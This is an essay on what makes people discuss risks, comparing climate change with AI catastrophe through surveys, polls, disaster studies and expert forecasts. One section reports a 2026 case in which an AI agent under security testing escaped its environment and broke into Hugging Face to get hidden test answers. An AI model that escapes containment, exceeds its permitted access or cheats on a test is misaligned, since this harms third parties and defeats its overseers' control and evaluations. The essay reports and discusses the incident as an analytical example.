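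Perlstein separated these influences with a statistical model. With perceived danger and people's own willingness to do the activity held constant, each extra point of social acceptance (also on a ten-point scale) was associated with a 0.07-point decrease in readiness to talk. Acceptance also worked indirectly, by making people more willing to take part. The published total decrease is 0.105 points, but it leaves out one route, in which greater willingness leads people to see less danger and so to talk less. That route adds 0.575 × 0.283 × 0.234 = 0.038, which brings the total to about 0.14. An activity that scores 7 for acceptance would therefore score about 0.4 points lower for talk than one that scores 4. Perceived danger had a larger effect than acceptance, with each extra point associated with a 0.23-point increase in readiness to talk.

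The university's summary of Perlstein's *Risk talk—but not if it rocks the boat* (2025), the article version of this study, calls the direct effect smaller but robust. Perlstein had designed the questions to measure whether people would speak well or badly of an activity. The answers did not form a consistent measure of this, so Perlstein reinterpreted them as showing how readily people would discuss the activity. In a later survey, 70% of respondents read the questions this way, while 26% thought they were about emphasising the positive side. The new interpretation is reasonable, but Perlstein chose it after seeing the data, and it should be tested in a new survey. All six activities are also things that people decide to do, unlike an AI catastrophe or climate change.

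### Shared problems and personal ones

In February 2025, Perlstein asked another sample of Dutch adults about the last conversation they had started about a health risk: what it was about, why they started it, what came of it and how they felt afterwards. The analysis covers 960 people, who answered in their own words.

Perlstein found that people who talked about epidemics, climate risk or pollution, which no individual can solve, mostly tried to make sense of the uncertainty together. They compared interpretations, worked out what counted as a reasonable response and sometimes looked for a joint solution. Conversations about risks that people see as their own responsibility, such as poor diet or injury, more often contained advice, encouragement to change and complaints about how hard it is to change. They could also lead to practical help. When an elderly man told his family that he was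 afraid of falling on walks, they offered to walk with him instead of discussing the risk.

If a danger had already materialised, for instance as an illness, people kept each other up to date and gave comfort.

Few respondents had started a conversation to get information, although exchanging information was the most popular motive in the conjoint experiment. Perlstein thinks people may see risk talk as more informational than it is. This matters for the climate research because the Yale panel study gives a large role to facts that friends pass on. If people are mainly working out how to feel about a shared danger, Peter may learn more from his daughter's worry than from anything she tells him about expert opinion.

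The study relies on people's memories of conversations they chose to start. It has no accounts from the people they talked to, and it can't show how often people wanted to raise a risk but decided against it. The questionnaire gave new viruses, side effects of medicines and unsafe activities as examples, which probably steered people away from subjects like AI.

### Where AI catastrophe fits

AI catastrophe has more in common with an epidemic or a nuclear accident than with smoking or skiing. It would harm people who never chose the risk, nobody can avoid it alone, and its likelihood is very uncertain. That makes it a collective risk, so people who discuss it would mostly be trying to make sense of it together, with little practical advice to give each other.

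Some of Perlstein's results predict that people would talk readily about AI catastrophe. Uncertainty gives them a reason to ask what others think. Few people regard the loss of human control as an ordinary part of life, although everyday chatbot use may make AI in general seem normal. People who see great danger should be the most willing to talk.

Other results predict less talk. People were less willing to discuss a risk they felt they knew little about, and most wanted a well-informed partner, who may be hard to find on this subject. Perlstein also draws on research into how people protect their image in conversation. Someone who warns of a danger that others don't see may look anxious or cowardly, and the warning implies that the listener has been ignorant or careless. Both problems are probably worse with a danger as strange as human extinction.

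Climate change is a reason to doubt the optimistic prediction, because it too is a collective and uncertain risk, yet most Americans rarely discuss it. People who live with flood risk, one of its most visible effects, rarely discuss that either. *Who Talks About Flood Risks and Climate Change Adaptation?* reports that half of the 1,612 coastal residents surveyed in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States had not interacted with anyone about flood risk and how to adapt to it. Those who had discussed it did so fewer than five times a year on average, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Half of People Living in Flood-Prone Areas Never Discuss Climate Risks*. The fact that a risk is collective may affect what people say about it without making them discuss it often.

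It is harder to predict whether talking about AI would alarm people or reassure them. The positive links for radiation and pollution suggest it would alarm them. But the biological research facility may be a closer match because, like AI, it offered benefits as well as dangers. In that case, the effect of talking depended on whether people initially saw more benefit or more danger. Conversation also makes a risk feel more personal when the speaker knows someone it has harmed, but nobody knows anyone harmed by an AI catastrophe.

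Suppose Peter likes his chatbot and talks about AI mostly with a neighbour who likes it too. If talk strengthens existing views, each conversation would leave them both a little less worried. A campaign that got everyone to talk more about AI, without changing who talks to whom, could produce many more conversations like theirs than like the one Anna has in mind.

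## What starts a conversation about AI catastrophe when there is no weather to point to?

The July heat made it easy for Anna to bring up global warming, but in September she had no similar cue for AI. How much this hindered her depends on how much climate conversations rely on the weather, and on whether news about AI can prompt conversations in the same way.

### What the weather adds to climate talk

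For *‘They Talk about the Weather, but No One Does Anything about It’*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked 805 US adults in June 2021 whether they had talked to a friend or relative about climate change in the past month. The 37% who said yes then described the conversation in their own words. The shares below, which combine some of the published categories, add up to more than 100% because some people mentioned two topics.

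| What people had talked about | Share of those who had talked |
|---|---|
| Weather: changing seasons, drought, fires, storms, heat waves | 36% |
| Climate change in general, or no detail given | 22% |
| What individuals can do, such as recycling | 13% |
| Harm to animals and the environment | 7% |
| Who or what is to blame | 7% |
| Doubts that climate change is real or serious | 6% |
| Policies, or contact with politicians | 5% |
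| Harm to future generations | 4% |
| Worry, or the importance of the issue | 3% |
| Anything else | 5% |

Weather was by far the most common conversation starter, even though the survey took place before that summer's large wildfires and a few days before a record heat wave in the Pacific Northwest. Some of the events people mentioned were distant or undramatic. A family in western Colorado discussed smoke from a fire in California, and a gardener in the Southwest talked with other growers about the longer growing season.

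Still, only about 13% of all 805 respondents had talked about the climate in connection with the weather. If none of them had talked about the climate, the share who had would have been about 24% instead of 37%. The real contribution of weather could be larger, because over a fifth of the answers were vague, or smaller, because the question was about the topic of the conversation and not what prompted it. Someone might bring up the climate because of a news article and mention the drought later. Either way, a good deal of climate talk seems to happen without the weather prompting it, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to talk about AI.

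Few people had talked about action, and those who had mostly mentioned their own habits. Only one of the 298 people who described a conversation mentioned writing to elected officials.

The researchers also asked the others why they had not talked about climate change, and 485 people gave an answer.

| Reason for not talking | Share of those who had not talked |
|---|---|
| It did not come up | 31% |
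| They did not care about it or feel affected | 24% |
| Other things mattered more, including COVID-19 | 19% |
| It was hard to discuss | 10% |
| They thought it was unreal or exaggerated | 10% |
| Talking would change nothing, or views were already known | 8% |
| They were too busy | 3% |
| Another reason, or none | 6% |

The most common reason, that the subject doesn't come up, fits the idea that people lack a cue. Only ten people said the subject was too contentious or political, and the researchers concluded that they had found no evidence of a spiral of silence. That conclusion may be premature, because a subject also doesn't come up when everyone in a family avoids it. The respondents had also chosen to take part for pay on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country.

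### Fifteen communities after a disaster

If ordinary weather gets some people talking about climate change, a disaster should get many more talking. Hilary Boudet, a public policy researcher at Oregon State University, and her colleagues looked for such conversations in 15 US communities, each hit between 2012 and 2015 by an extreme weather event that killed at least four people.

*This year's extreme fires and floods may change what Americans think* (Giordono, Boudet and Zanocco, 2021) draws on 4,610 newspaper articles and 203 opinion pieces from the year after each event, interviews with 164 officials, emergency staff and community leaders, and a survey of 1,756 residents in ten of the communities. The team measured discussion by the share of interviewees who connected the event to climate change, and by the number of articles, local leaders or organisations, and local initiatives that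 did so. In the communities that made the connection, most interviewees had noticed the discussion and the local press had reported it more than once. At least one leader or organisation had raised it, and someone had started an effort to educate people or take action.

Nine of the 15 communities showed evidence of public discussion of climate change after extreme weather, according to Oregon State University's *Partisanship and event characteristics shape climate change discussions after extreme weather* (2019). Discussion was more likely when scientists were fairly confident that climate change had contributed to the event, particularly in places that leaned Democratic or had highly educated residents. Local environmental groups and earlier press coverage of climate change also affected how a community reacted.

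Both conditions plausibly affect whether an event prompts people to talk about climate change. If scientists will not say that warming contributed to a tornado, a resident who brings up climate change has little evidence to cite. Where many residents distrust climate warnings, some interviewees thought that raising the subject during the recovery would look like using a tragedy for political ends. Even in the nine communities, climate change was often a minor issue compared with emergency management and the local economy.

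*Do extreme weather events spur local discussion and action about climate change?* found little sign that people organised around climate change after extreme weather. Communities did prepare for the next disaster, for instance by buying snowploughs or building tornado-safe rooms, whether or not they had discussed the climate. The paper suggests that conversations may go better in "near-miss" places, where people saw the damage nearby but are not grieving. It also describes Richland, South Carolina, where people talked more about climate change after floods in 2015 despite a strong reluctance to use the term "global warming".

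The study has no comparison group of communities without a disaster, so it can show which disasters people linked to the climate but not how much extra discussion those disasters caused. It also measures only public discussion, in newspapers and among local leaders, so it could miss conversations within families.

### Bad weather and what people blame for it

Event attribution is the estimate of how much climate change raised the likelihood or strength of a given weather event. Scientists estimate how often such an event happens in today's climate and how often it would happen without human emissions, then compare the two. If a town now has a certain kind of heat wave once in ten years and would otherwise have had it once in thirty, climate change has made it three times as likely. Over thirty years the town can expect three such heat waves instead of one, though nobody can say which of the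 three would have happened anyway.

The public ranks extreme events somewhat differently from scientists. For *Comparing public and scientific extreme event attribution to climate change* (2024), Zanocco, Mote and colleagues asked 1,071 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in linking five types of event to human-caused climate change. Wildfires came first (3.26), followed by extreme heat (3.05), heavy rain and flooding (2.91), hurricanes (2.86) and tornadoes (2.73). In the 2016 scientific assessment they used for comparison, confidence was highest for heat and lower for wildfires. The effect of a weather cue may therefore depend more on what people have seen and heard about an event than on the strength of the scientific evidence.

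In April 2026, 46% of Americans told the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication that they had personally experienced the effects of global warming, and 53% disagreed. More Americans than that have probably experienced extreme weather. In Change Research's *Americans Feel Climate Events, Split on Federal Action* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents reported at least one extreme weather event in the past year. The two polls used different questions and samples, so they are only roughly comparable, but the gap fits the idea that people can live through a heat wave without seeing it as an effect of global warming. Politics affects whether people make that connection. In a late 2025 Muhlenberg College survey, eight in ten Democrats but only a third of Republicans said they had felt the effects of climate change, a larger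 difference than the weather could explain.

It is hard to learn from surveys whether experience changes minds, because people who already worry about climate change are more likely to report having experienced it. Peter Howe of Utah State University, who reviewed the research, explains this in an interview in *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change* (Grossmann, 2023). Studies that use weather records instead of people's own reports give mixed results. One of the stronger findings is that people express more concern when it is hotter than usual where they live, but the effect doesn't last long.

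Howe also worked on a study of Californians who lost power in 2019, when utilities shut it off to prevent wildfires. They were more likely than similar people who kept their power to want a petrol generator, and less likely to want an electric car. The two groups had the same opinions on climate policy. Howe adds that the weather so far is milder than what is coming, so past studies may underestimate future effects.

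The largest international study, *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025), combined a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of the share of each country's population exposed to seven kinds of extreme weather. People who thought climate change had worsened their country's weather supported climate policies more. Exposure itself did not predict support for five of the seven kinds of weather. Support was higher in countries with more exposure to wildfires and lower in those with more exposure to heavy rain, but both links disappeared when the researchers accounted for land area and belief in climate change.

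The study measures exposure as a national average, so it cannot show how people who had been flooded themselves responded. The link between attribution and policy support may also run the other way, since people who already favour climate policies have a reason to blame climate change for a storm.

An experiment can deal with that second problem. In *Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather*, Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 10,813 people in India, Britain and the United States to read a short text. Some read about cheetahs, and others read about the harm that heat waves and floods do. Four further groups read the same paragraph about harm plus a sentence giving scientists' estimate that climate change had made heat waves, or floods, at least three times (or 200%) more likely in 2023.

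The added sentence strengthened the belief it addressed. The share of people who thought climate change had made extreme weather much more likely was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points higher than in the cheetah group. Worry rose by at most 0.06 standard deviations and support for government action by at most 0.03, both only in the groups that read about heat waves. No version made people more likely to click a link to find out more, and only 3.2% clicked. The researchers measured all this right after people finished reading, so the effects may have faded by the next day.

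The paragraph about harm also raised the belief a little on its own, without mentioning climate change. Some people evidently make the link themselves once they think about floods and heat. But on this evidence, neither the weather nor a sentence about its cause takes people much further than thinking of climate change. Ettinger (2023), in *Seizing the teachable moment*, concludes from similar findings that extreme weather is an opening somebody has to use, and adapts a method for talking to patients about smoking to conversations after a fire or heat wave.

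### AI news that could start a conversation

Several kinds of news could start a conversation about AI catastrophe: cyberattacks that use AI, misbehaviour by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), job losses, and warnings from the people who build the technology.

A striking case of misbehaviour came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Reuters, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, 2026). According to Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws, and had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. The agent got out of the supposedly isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging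 Face to get the hidden answers to the test. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data.

OpenAI expects more attacks of this kind as models get better at hacking (Rowe, 2026, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*). If OpenAI is right, there will be more such cues for conversation, including some from people who deliberately use AI to attack others.

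Warnings from developers became regular news in September. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance of an existential disaster within a decade at more than 10%. Leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown.

Job losses are closer to most people's lives. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture driverless trucks on the motorway all day and night. That is still a forecast, but Theusch doesn't need the danger explained to him because he knows the road and the work.

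All of these cues except a lost job usually reach people through the news. Peter notices a heat wave whether or not anyone reports it, but he would never have heard of the escaped agent if the two companies had kept quiet. They are also his only sources on what happened, and both have reputations to protect.

### Whether the events of 2026 changed anything

By September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A Politico poll reported in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) found that most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

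It is much harder to show that any event raised the level of worry. A September poll by Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since they began asking in March. But the September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about as precise, the margin on the difference is about 4 points, so the rise could be chance. In late September, 53% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March, even though the July hack and the September warnings had happened in between. However, someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer to a question about daily life.

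We also can't get a trend by comparing different polls. In October, Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reported that 57% of Americans had a negative view of AI. That is 18 points above the Reuters figure from a month before, but nearly half the people in the Reuters poll were unsure or did not answer, so the two polls probably offered different choices.

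All of these figures measure concern, and much less is known about how often people talk about AI. In the Reuters poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, but we don't know how many of them discussed it. There seems to be no published survey that asked people how often they discussed AI both before and after one of these events, and no analysis of whether they searched for AI risk more often. Many people who worry about climate change rarely discuss it, which is a reason not to assume that people worried about AI talked about it more.

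Such a study would also be harder to do than one on climate. Researchers can compare counties that a hurricane hit with counties it missed, but news about an AI company reaches the whole country at once. The best available method may be to ask a few hundred new people every week how often they talk about AI, and to see whether the reported frequency jumps after a news event.

### A heat wave and a hacked company

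Suppose that Anna tells Peter in July that climate change has made heat like this three times more likely. He can doubt the figure or the cause, but not the heat. If she is right, much of what she fears for her son consists of more nights like the last one, hotter and closer together. The heat wave is a small instance of the harm she predicts. (This is less true of the worst climate scenarios, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, which a hot kitchen does not much resemble.)

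In September she tells him about the AI agent that broke into Hugging Face. Nobody died, and the known damage was a few credentials and some data. She fears that far more capable systems will escape human control for good. The break-in is at best an early sign of that, and Peter has to decide how much such a sign should move him.

The answer depends on how surprising the incident would be if there were no such danger. Suppose Peter starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that AI will permanently escape human control. If that danger is real, he thinks, an incident like this was 90% likely to happen by now. But software often does things its makers did not intend, so he thinks it was 60% likely even if the danger is not real. His new estimate should be

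(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.07

or about 7%. Anna thinks that an agent would hardly ever hack another company unless something was badly wrong with how people control AI. If Peter accepted this and put 10% in place of 60%, the same incident would take him from 5% to about 32%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree on every fact in a news story and still disagree about what it means.

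Experts disagreed in a similar way. Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, called the hack a "warning shot" in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that the same skills help defenders, and that investors take a story about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful. Peter might well make the point about investors himself. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had done what it was asked to do, and had cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task, and that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended.

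Event attribution can estimate how much emissions changed the odds of a heat wave, because climate scientists have long weather records and can model a world without emissions. Scientists can't settle what the hack shows about the risk of catastrophe in the same way, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to work out how often an escaped agent comes before one.

### Whether misbehaving agents are closer to the feared harm

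Campaigners can reply that some AI incidents are closer to catastrophe than others. Permanent loss of human control is part of what AI catastrophe means, and in July people temporarily lost control of an AI system. The agent pursued its task past the limits its developers had set, and at first neither company knew. On this view, the hack was a small instance of losing control, much as a hot week is a small instance of warming.

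The reply is right about the kind of failure, and job losses involve no comparable failure. A company can replace all its drivers with software that does exactly what its owners want, so even mass unemployment would be little evidence about whether people can keep control of AI. A cyberattack that a criminal carries out with AI is also different, because the criminal is still in control, but it is relevant to the fear that someone will use AI to cause mass death.

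But even with this reply, the incident resembles AI catastrophe less than a hot July resembles further warming. The agent was trying to get the answers to a test, and these accounts do not describe it trying to stop people from regaining control. Anna still has to argue that stronger systems would behave the same way with larger aims, and that people would permanently lose control as a result. Someone who points to a hot July does not need a similar argument, because further warming gradually brings more of the same heat.

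The incidents that fit best may also not be the ones that worry people most. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents. In the survey that Ortutay and Sanders report, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Someone like Theusch would probably be glad to talk about driverless trucks, but Anna would then have to get from losing a job to losing control of AI, and he might reasonably feel she had changed the subject. If she starts with the agent that hacked Hugging Face, they are already talking about control, but she has to explain why he should care about a company he has never heard of.

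## What do a shorter history of concern and divided experts change?

Global warming became a major public issue in the late 1980s. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that warming had begun, and governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to summarise the research. In 2023 the IPCC concluded that human activities had "unequivocally" caused the warming. AI catastrophe has been widely discussed only since about 2023, and experts disagree on how likely it is. Someone who raises it with a relative may therefore meet fewer fixed opinions, but has no expert consensus to cite.

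### How concern about AI extinction has changed

Scientists have discussed machines that match human intelligence since Alan Turing's time, but few other people saw them as a threat to humanity. When YouGov first asked people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, in 2016, only 5% chose robots or AI (YouGov, 2023). The share jumped by 10 points in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

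Researchers have asked Americans many of the same questions about global warming since 2008. Comparable long-run polling on AI is rare, as Our World in Data points out. One exception is a question about how concerned Americans are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults this question in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) asked it again that November. MarketingProfs, a marketing trade site, reports the result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports two more results.

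| Date of poll | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | not given | not given | 36% |
| March 2025 | not given | not given | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

The fall between April 2023 and the end of 2024 is too large to be chance. It would fit with news stories alarming people in early 2023 and the alarm then wearing off, but the polls sampled different people each time, so we can't tell whether individuals changed their minds. The rise in 2025 is less certain. If each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, the margin on the difference between two polls is nearly 6 points, which is about the size of the rise.

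The question is also ambiguous. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that "concerned" could refer to how likely people think extinction is or to how bad it would be.

In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The 73% is 30 points higher than the June 2025 figure, but this doesn't mean that concern rose by that much, because Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to survival, which is a lower bar than the end of the human race.

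Opinions on everyday harm had barely moved since the spring. 53% expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm, while in March 55% had expected more harm. The March figure was up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). So people had become much more negative about everyday AI before the July hack and the September warnings, but didn't become more negative afterwards. We can't tell whether fear of extinction followed the same pattern, because we have no earlier answer to the survival question.

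### Whether newer opinions are easier to change

Psychologists call an attitude strong if it lasts, resists persuasion and affects what a person does. Peter has had decades to form an opinion on the climate, defend it in arguments and connect it with his politics. His opinion on AI catastrophe may be a few months old. Anna might therefore change his mind about AI more easily, but the change might also fade sooner.

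Americans' opinions on extinction from AI seem weak. In an early survey that offered verbal answers, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, estimated that 66% of US adults thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". In June 2023 it asked a new sample for a percentage chance by 2100 instead, and estimated that only 13% would answer zero. The median answer was 15%. It is hard to believe that so many people had changed their minds, so probably many had no firm opinion and their answers depended on how the researchers asked.

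Even people who expect AI to drive humanity extinct seem to give the risk little weight. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% of voters thought extinction was possible but did not rank AI that high. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction therefore had other priorities. They may not have thought about it much, or they may have decided that they could do nothing about it.

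None of this shows that weak opinions change more and then revert, though election advertising offers some support for the idea. In the United States, television adverts in the 2006 races below presidential level changed voters' preferences more than adverts in the 2000 presidential race did, but the effect of the 2006 adverts faded faster. This is what we would expect, because voters usually know less about candidates for lower office. But the races also differed in other ways, and an advert is very different from a conversation with a daughter.

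Experiments with conversations and written messages give a less clear picture. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot, and 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on their opinions remained a month later. The result was similar for climate change, an older subject. In *Communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, a survey of 6,301 US adults, 40% of the effect of a statement about the scientific consensus remained after 26 days. The effect lasted best among people who doubted or dismissed climate change. If firm opinions simply reverted after a challenge, we would expect it to last worst in this group.

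Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, waited longer before measuring opinions again. Human persuaders and AI systems argued for British policy positions in text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. The humans initially changed people's agreement by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems by 12.9. Five to ten months later, only 0.4 points of the humans' effect remained (about 5%), and 1.9 points of the AI systems' effect (about 15%).

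These results suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If people lost 60% of the effect every month, the share left after five months would be

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.01

or about 1%, which is less than either group kept. But the human persuaders had still lost nearly all their influence. They were strangers to the people they talked to, and a relative might do better, not least because relatives talk again.

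To find out whether a subject's newness matters, researchers would have to try to persuade similar people about an old subject and a new one, with equally good arguments, and follow them for the same length of time. None of these experiments did that. For now, it is reasonable to expect one supper with Anna to have little effect on Peter by the spring, whether they talk about AI or the climate.

Learning more about AI may not calm Peter. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it might end the human race, compared with 36% of Americans overall. But people who were already worried may have read more about it.

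### What a speaker can pass on about the climate

The indirect path in the Yale panel study runs through perceived scientific agreement, and speakers can convey that agreement with a simple figure. According to the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, six independent studies found that 90% to 100% of climate scientists are convinced that humans are causing global warming. A more recent study put the share as high as 98%.

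After more than three decades of publicity, many Americans still don't know that most scientists think global warming is happening. In April 2026, 54% knew this, 25% thought there was a lot of disagreement among scientists, and 19% said they didn't know enough to answer. Anna therefore has a fair chance of telling someone something new.

People learn how much scientists agree more easily than they are persuaded by that agreement. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message about scientific consensus raised people's estimates of agreement among scientists by about 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the facts by only about 0.12.

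It also matters how many scientists agree. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked 847 Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists accepted human-caused warming, and to rate their own belief at each level. On average, belief rose by 0.24 points for each extra point of agreement. If a speaker had to report 50% agreement instead of 97%, the listener's belief would be lower by about

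47 × 0.24 = 11 points

on a 100-point scale. The same people rated all five levels, so they may have guessed that the researchers expected their answers to rise.

When more scientists agreed, respondents also thought those in the majority were more skilled, but more biased. About a quarter of respondents believed less, on average, as agreement rose. A field whose members argue in public might therefore have a small advantage, because they are harder to accuse of conspiring.

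Learning about a field's history can also increase belief in its findings. Orchinik and colleagues gave another group a paragraph about the long history and foundations of climate science. The paragraph did not mention how likely human-caused warming was, but this group's belief in it was 2.4 points higher than that of people given only the agreement figures. Research on AI catastrophe is younger and has fewer settled results, so a similar paragraph about it would probably have less effect.

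### What AI experts think

AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of the best-known survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, and 1,321 of them estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, the outcome closest to AI catastrophe as defined here. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question to study a Harvard event.

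The mean is more than three times the median because some researchers gave very high answers. Five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would have the same median and mean. Anna could truthfully tell Peter that the typical researcher sees a one in 20 chance, or that the average estimate is about one in six, and these would sound like quite different warnings.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains the most recent estimates, from May and June 2026. AI experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. They answered separately for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

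| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The figures do not show that experts have become more or less worried since 2023. The older question included permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, and did not specify how fast AI would progress.

Optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. That disagreement is about politics as much as computer science, and better knowledge of AI systems would not settle it.

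Well-known individuals differ far more than the medians suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton is at 10 to 20%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, at 10 to 25%. Some of the gap may exist because "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe.

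It is also unclear who counts as an expert. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. A worried speaker can take this to mean that the sceptics haven't studied the problem, but a sceptic can reply that people go into AI safety because they are already worried. This is less of a problem for climate scientists because they study the warming itself.

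### Why a probability is harder to repeat

Suppose Anna tells Peter that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet. He can repeat this fairly accurately to his neighbour a week later. If she tells him that the median AI researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, he has more to remember, including what the 5% refers to and that half the researchers gave at least that much, and he may well remember only that the experts think AI will probably be fine.

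The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% could even reassure Peter. In June 2023, the median American put the chance of extinction from AI at 15%. But the most common answer among Americans was about 1%, so that estimate might also alarm a lot of people. Anna would do well to ask Peter for his own guess before she quotes the researchers' figure.

Experts are more worried than the public about smaller disasters. The median expert on the 2026 panel saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, while members of the public put the chance at 35%. This forecast would be easier for Peter to understand and more likely to surprise him. But 50 deaths is far short of the catastrophe Anna fears, and she would still have to explain how one might lead to the other.

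Forecasts also go out of date. The 2026 experts' estimate for 2100 rises from 2% to 10% if AI progress turns out to be rapid, so a figure Peter learned a year ago may no longer represent what experts think. The climate consensus, by contrast, has been safe to repeat for many years.

Comparing a consensus about climate change with a forecast about AI is slightly unfair. Nearly all climate scientists agree on what is causing the warming, but they don't necessarily agree on the chance that it will destroy civilisation. A fairer comparison would use a claim about AI's danger that nearly every expert accepts. Anna can partly meet that standard by saying that half of the researchers who answered in 2023 gave at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, which is easy to repeat but falls short of a consensus.

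If Peter looks up the survey, he may find Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which reports critics' view that speculation about the future distracts from harms AI already poses, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The survey's lead researcher argues in the *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how sound the survey's methods are. Anna would then have to defend the survey before she could use its result.

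### Experiments on telling people what experts think

There seems to be no published experiment on whether people worry more about an AI catastrophe after being told how likely AI experts think one is. The closest is *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), which reports two experiments on AI that benefits society. Messages about scientific consensus made people think more scientists agreed. This led to more favourable beliefs and more hope, which in turn increased support for AI research.

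These experiments suggest that claims about expert agreement can affect opinions on AI, much as they do on climate change. But the abstract reports only indirect effects, and the messages were about AI's benefits. AI's supporters can also use this method. Peter might hear from Anna that many experts are frightened and from someone else that scientists agree AI will do good, and both claims could be true.

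In one study, Americans who read that 65% of scientists supported expanding nuclear power raised their estimates of scientific agreement, but this did not make them see nuclear power more favourably. Support for a policy differs from belief in a danger, so this is only a hint that a modest majority may not persuade people.

### What could take the place of a consensus

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent people in AI companies and research signed it. Experts who disagree about the size of the risk could equally sign it, whether they put the chance of extinction at 2% or 50%. But a list of signatories doesn't show how many experts would refuse to sign, so unlike the climate figure, it can't show what share of experts agree.

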